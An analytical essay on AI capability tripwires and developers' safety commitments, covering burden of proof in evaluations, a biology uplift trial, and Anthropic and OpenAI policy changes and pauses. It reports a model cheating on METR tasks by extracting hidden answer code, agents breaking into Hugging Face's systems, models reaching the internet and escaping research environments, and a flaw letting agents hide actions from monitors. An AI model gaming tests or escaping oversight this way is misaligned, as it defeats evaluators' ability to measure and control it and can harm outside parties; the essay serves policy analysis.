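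The response is also expensive. Suppose that delaying a model costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. By the cost rule for setting thresholds, the delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 1% likely. But if only one in 20 models with the dangerous ability would cause a catastrophe before the safeguards were ready, the delay is worthwhile only when the model is more than 20% likely to have the ability. Two people who agree about a test result can therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they may estimate these costs and probabilities differently.

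Unlike smoke, a dangerous ability persists, so if the developer misses it, every later use of the model goes unprotected until another test detects it. The effects of a false alarm can also last, because expensive safeguards stay in place until somebody shows that they are unnecessary. Once a tripwire has fired, it gives no warning of further growth in the same ability, so the developer needs to have already defined the next one.

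A test may miss an ability that better prompts or tools would bring out, and a model that has seen similar questions in training may pass without having the ability being tested.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete at least 20% of a certain kind of task. The model passes 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 4% to 31%, so the test does not show whether the model is above or below the 20% threshold.

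The tripwire fires under the rule "act unless the threshold is ruled out", because 31% is above 20%, but not under the rule "act only if crossing is shown", because 4% is below 20%. The table shows how often each rule would give the wrong result for a model with a true success rate of 10%, below the danger level, and for one at 30%, above it.

| Rule | Passes out of 30 needed to fire | False alarm for a model at 10% | Miss for a model at 30% |
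|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless the model is shown to be below 20% | 2 | 82% | 0.03% |
| Act if the model passes 20% of the tasks | 6 | 7% | 8% |
| Act only if the model is shown to be above 20% | 12 | under 0.01% | 84% |
| Act only if the model is shown to be above 10% | 8 | 0.8% | 28% |

The first three rows use the same test and 20% threshold, yet the false-alarm rate falls from 82% to almost zero. A company could publish a threshold that looks cautious, then make it nearly useless by requiring proof that a model had crossed it. A target for a tripwire therefore has to specify the burden of proof as well as the threshold.

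More data would make the choice of rule matter less. With 300 independent tasks instead of 30, the first rule would falsely flag the model at 10% well under 1% of the time, and the third rule would miss the model at 30% only a few per cent of the time.

A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing one is little evidence that it has the dangerous ability. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes even the limit evals, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise.

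### What a safety margin adds

The last row of the table uses a threshold of 10%, half the danger level, and still requires proof. This reduces the miss rate for the model at 30% from 84% to 28%, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.8% for the model at 10%. An early threshold can therefore provide some of the same protection as a more cautious burden of proof.

A tripwire that fires at 10% also gives the developer time to prepare. If models keep improving, the developer will only have adopted safeguards a few months before it needed them, but if progress stalls, it will keep paying for safeguards it does not need.

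It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), so that tests would give a warning well before a larger model reached the threshold. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that only just avoids the warning in one test could have four times as much effective compute by the next, leaving only a further 1.5-fold increase before the threshold.

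Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. The change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. Anthropic also acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The admission is a good argument against false precision, but the same uncertainty could equally have justified a larger buffer.

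### The novice biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a limit eval than most tests are. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 chosen at random could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

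This result is only weak reassurance because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect it. The trial would have needed roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks to get more out of the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the tripwire were a twofold improvement, the rule "act unless ruled out" would trigger action, but "act only if shown" would not. The interval implies roughly a 13% chance that the true improvement is more than twofold, if its logarithm is about normally distributed. At that probability, a developer could call the result negative even though expensive precautions against a severe danger would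 be justified.

Partial progress gave a clearer signal. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage, so a developer could base an early threshold on such stages instead of waiting for people to complete the task.

The trial also shows a problem with tripwires that use an absolute success rate. The 95% interval for the AI group runs from about 1% to 13%, which does not rule out Karnofsky's 10%. The interval for the internet group runs from about 2% to 15%, so the same rule would fire for a search engine. His ideal experiment avoids this by including a control group and testing whether people with the AI model do better. It would also give people more time than Hong and colleagues could, and both groups might then succeed more often.

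Large trials take so long that their results may describe outdated models. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Anthropic (2026) reports the same problem with a laboratory trial it supported. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. In this "zone of ambiguity", Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution.

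### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers are sometimes unsure what counts as a pass. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable released model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

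METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Suppose a tripwire were set at 30 hours. If the company had to act unless it could rule out that the threshold had been crossed, it would act on any of the three readings, but if it went by the best estimate, it would act on only two. So how cheating is treated could decide the outcome as easily as the burden of proof.

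METR considered none of the readings robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models, and METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below even the lower threshold, High. METR's conclusion is probably right, but a trend is least reliable when a model makes a sudden jump, which is one of the things a tripwire should detect.

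METR also discloses that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of them, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress

AI that speeds up AI research is among Karnofsky's proposed tripwires. Anthropic's version 3.4 gives two ways to cross this threshold. Models could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because AI had automated much of the research. At double the pace, one year would bring as much progress as two ordinary years, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

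Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The long baseline makes one unusually good model less likely to set off a false alarm. If Anthropic waited to observe a full year at double the rate, the 81-fold growth would already have happened, so the policy lets it act when it either observes or expects a doubling.

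The company has revised this test twice since February 2026. In April it specified that progress in AI capabilities, rather than researchers' productivity, must double. In July it decided the threshold is not crossed if progress stays steady, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

If a chip shortage halved the rate of progress while AI research tools doubled it, the overall pace would look normal and the tripwire would not trigger, even though half of the progress depended on AI. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. This is reasonable while the shortage lasts, but if it ended suddenly, progress could double with no earlier warning. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, and acknowledges that the current threshold has been hard to turn into a workable test.

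### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI gave precautionary High ratings to models in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. It had also said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. If every model gets the same rating, the rating no longer distinguishes one model from another, and its safeguards become standard practice. Using a tripwire this way is sensible when the safeguards are practical to apply to every model, but a company could not pause work on every model.

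A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of capability for its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

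On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

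OpenAI later judged that the first alarm was true, and acting on it brought stricter security 25 days before the confirmation. A single case is weak evidence of how often "cannot rule out" will turn out to be right. The final rating also took some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and OpenAI describes attacks on only a few.

The Critical rating did not prevent a release. OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient and planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. An if-then commitment allows a release if the safeguards work, but safeguards also have error rates. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity rules, which left about one in 12 for other safeguards to handle.

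### Did the developers stop?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) OpenAI paused because of an accident in July, rather than because a model had reached a capability threshold. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

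Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

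The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified the fixes.

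These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt expensive work after an escape, but weaker evidence that it obeys tripwires. Neither news report mentions a condition set in advance that required the September pause or determined when it could end. Without a restart condition, a company under pressure can declare the problem solved whenever it likes. One possible condition is that 300 escape attempts by independent testers all fail. By the rule of three, that would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 1% per attempt, although the attempts would be less independent if agents learned from one another's failures.

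Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training before the tripwire was triggered. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring a temporary pause if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy without the pledge.

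Anthropic says it made the rewrite partly because its tests were ambiguous, governments were slow to act, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the higher levels alone. It also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

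In Version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Another promise applies if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

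### Firm triggers or judgement

Supporters of firm triggers want a company to decide how it will respond before it has a valuable model waiting for release. Karnofsky adds that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and that a fixed threshold gives security and safety teams a deadline. Anthropic says its old policy did push it to develop stronger safeguards, which supports the last point.

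Relying on judgement also makes it hard to tell whether a company changed a tripwire because it learned something or because it was backing away from a commitment. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an AI model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a reason to run further tests. It said its original threshold did not justify those safeguards. That may be correct, but a company under commercial pressure could give the same explanation. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders consider the 2026 change a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

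The main objection to a firm trigger is that it is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. Under a fixed limit on time horizons, whether a company had to stop work on GPT-5.6 Sol might have depended on how it counted cheating. A trigger tied to capability test scores can also miss the most important event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which led to a two-week pause. Semafor describes Anthropic's change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, and flexibility has advantages when the evidence is as unclear as it was in the biology trial.

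A firm rule can have several thresholds. A developer could commit to extra tests at a low threshold, stronger safeguards at a higher one and a pause at the highest, so that a false alarm at the lowest would lead only to more testing. The rule could also list incidents, such as an agent escaping onto the internet, as triggers alongside test scores.

Competition is a more serious objection because better measurement can't remove it. A pause by one company may achieve little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Karnofsky's primer suggests an "escape clause", which lets a developer abandon its commitment if someone without such a commitment is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new policy looks similar but reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, whereas a developer with an escape clause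 has to pause unless it can show that a rival is close.

The two rules give the same result when everyone knows where the competitors stand. But companies keep their unreleased models secret, so a developer often won't be able to show where its competitors stand. In that case it would have to pause under the escape clause but could continue under Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to solve this, and argues that regulation, and probably international coordination, will be necessary in the long run. An outside regulator could require all the leading companies to stop at the same threshold, which would remove much of the competitive reason to continue. The regulator would still have to decide what to do about a model that passes 4 of 30 tasks.
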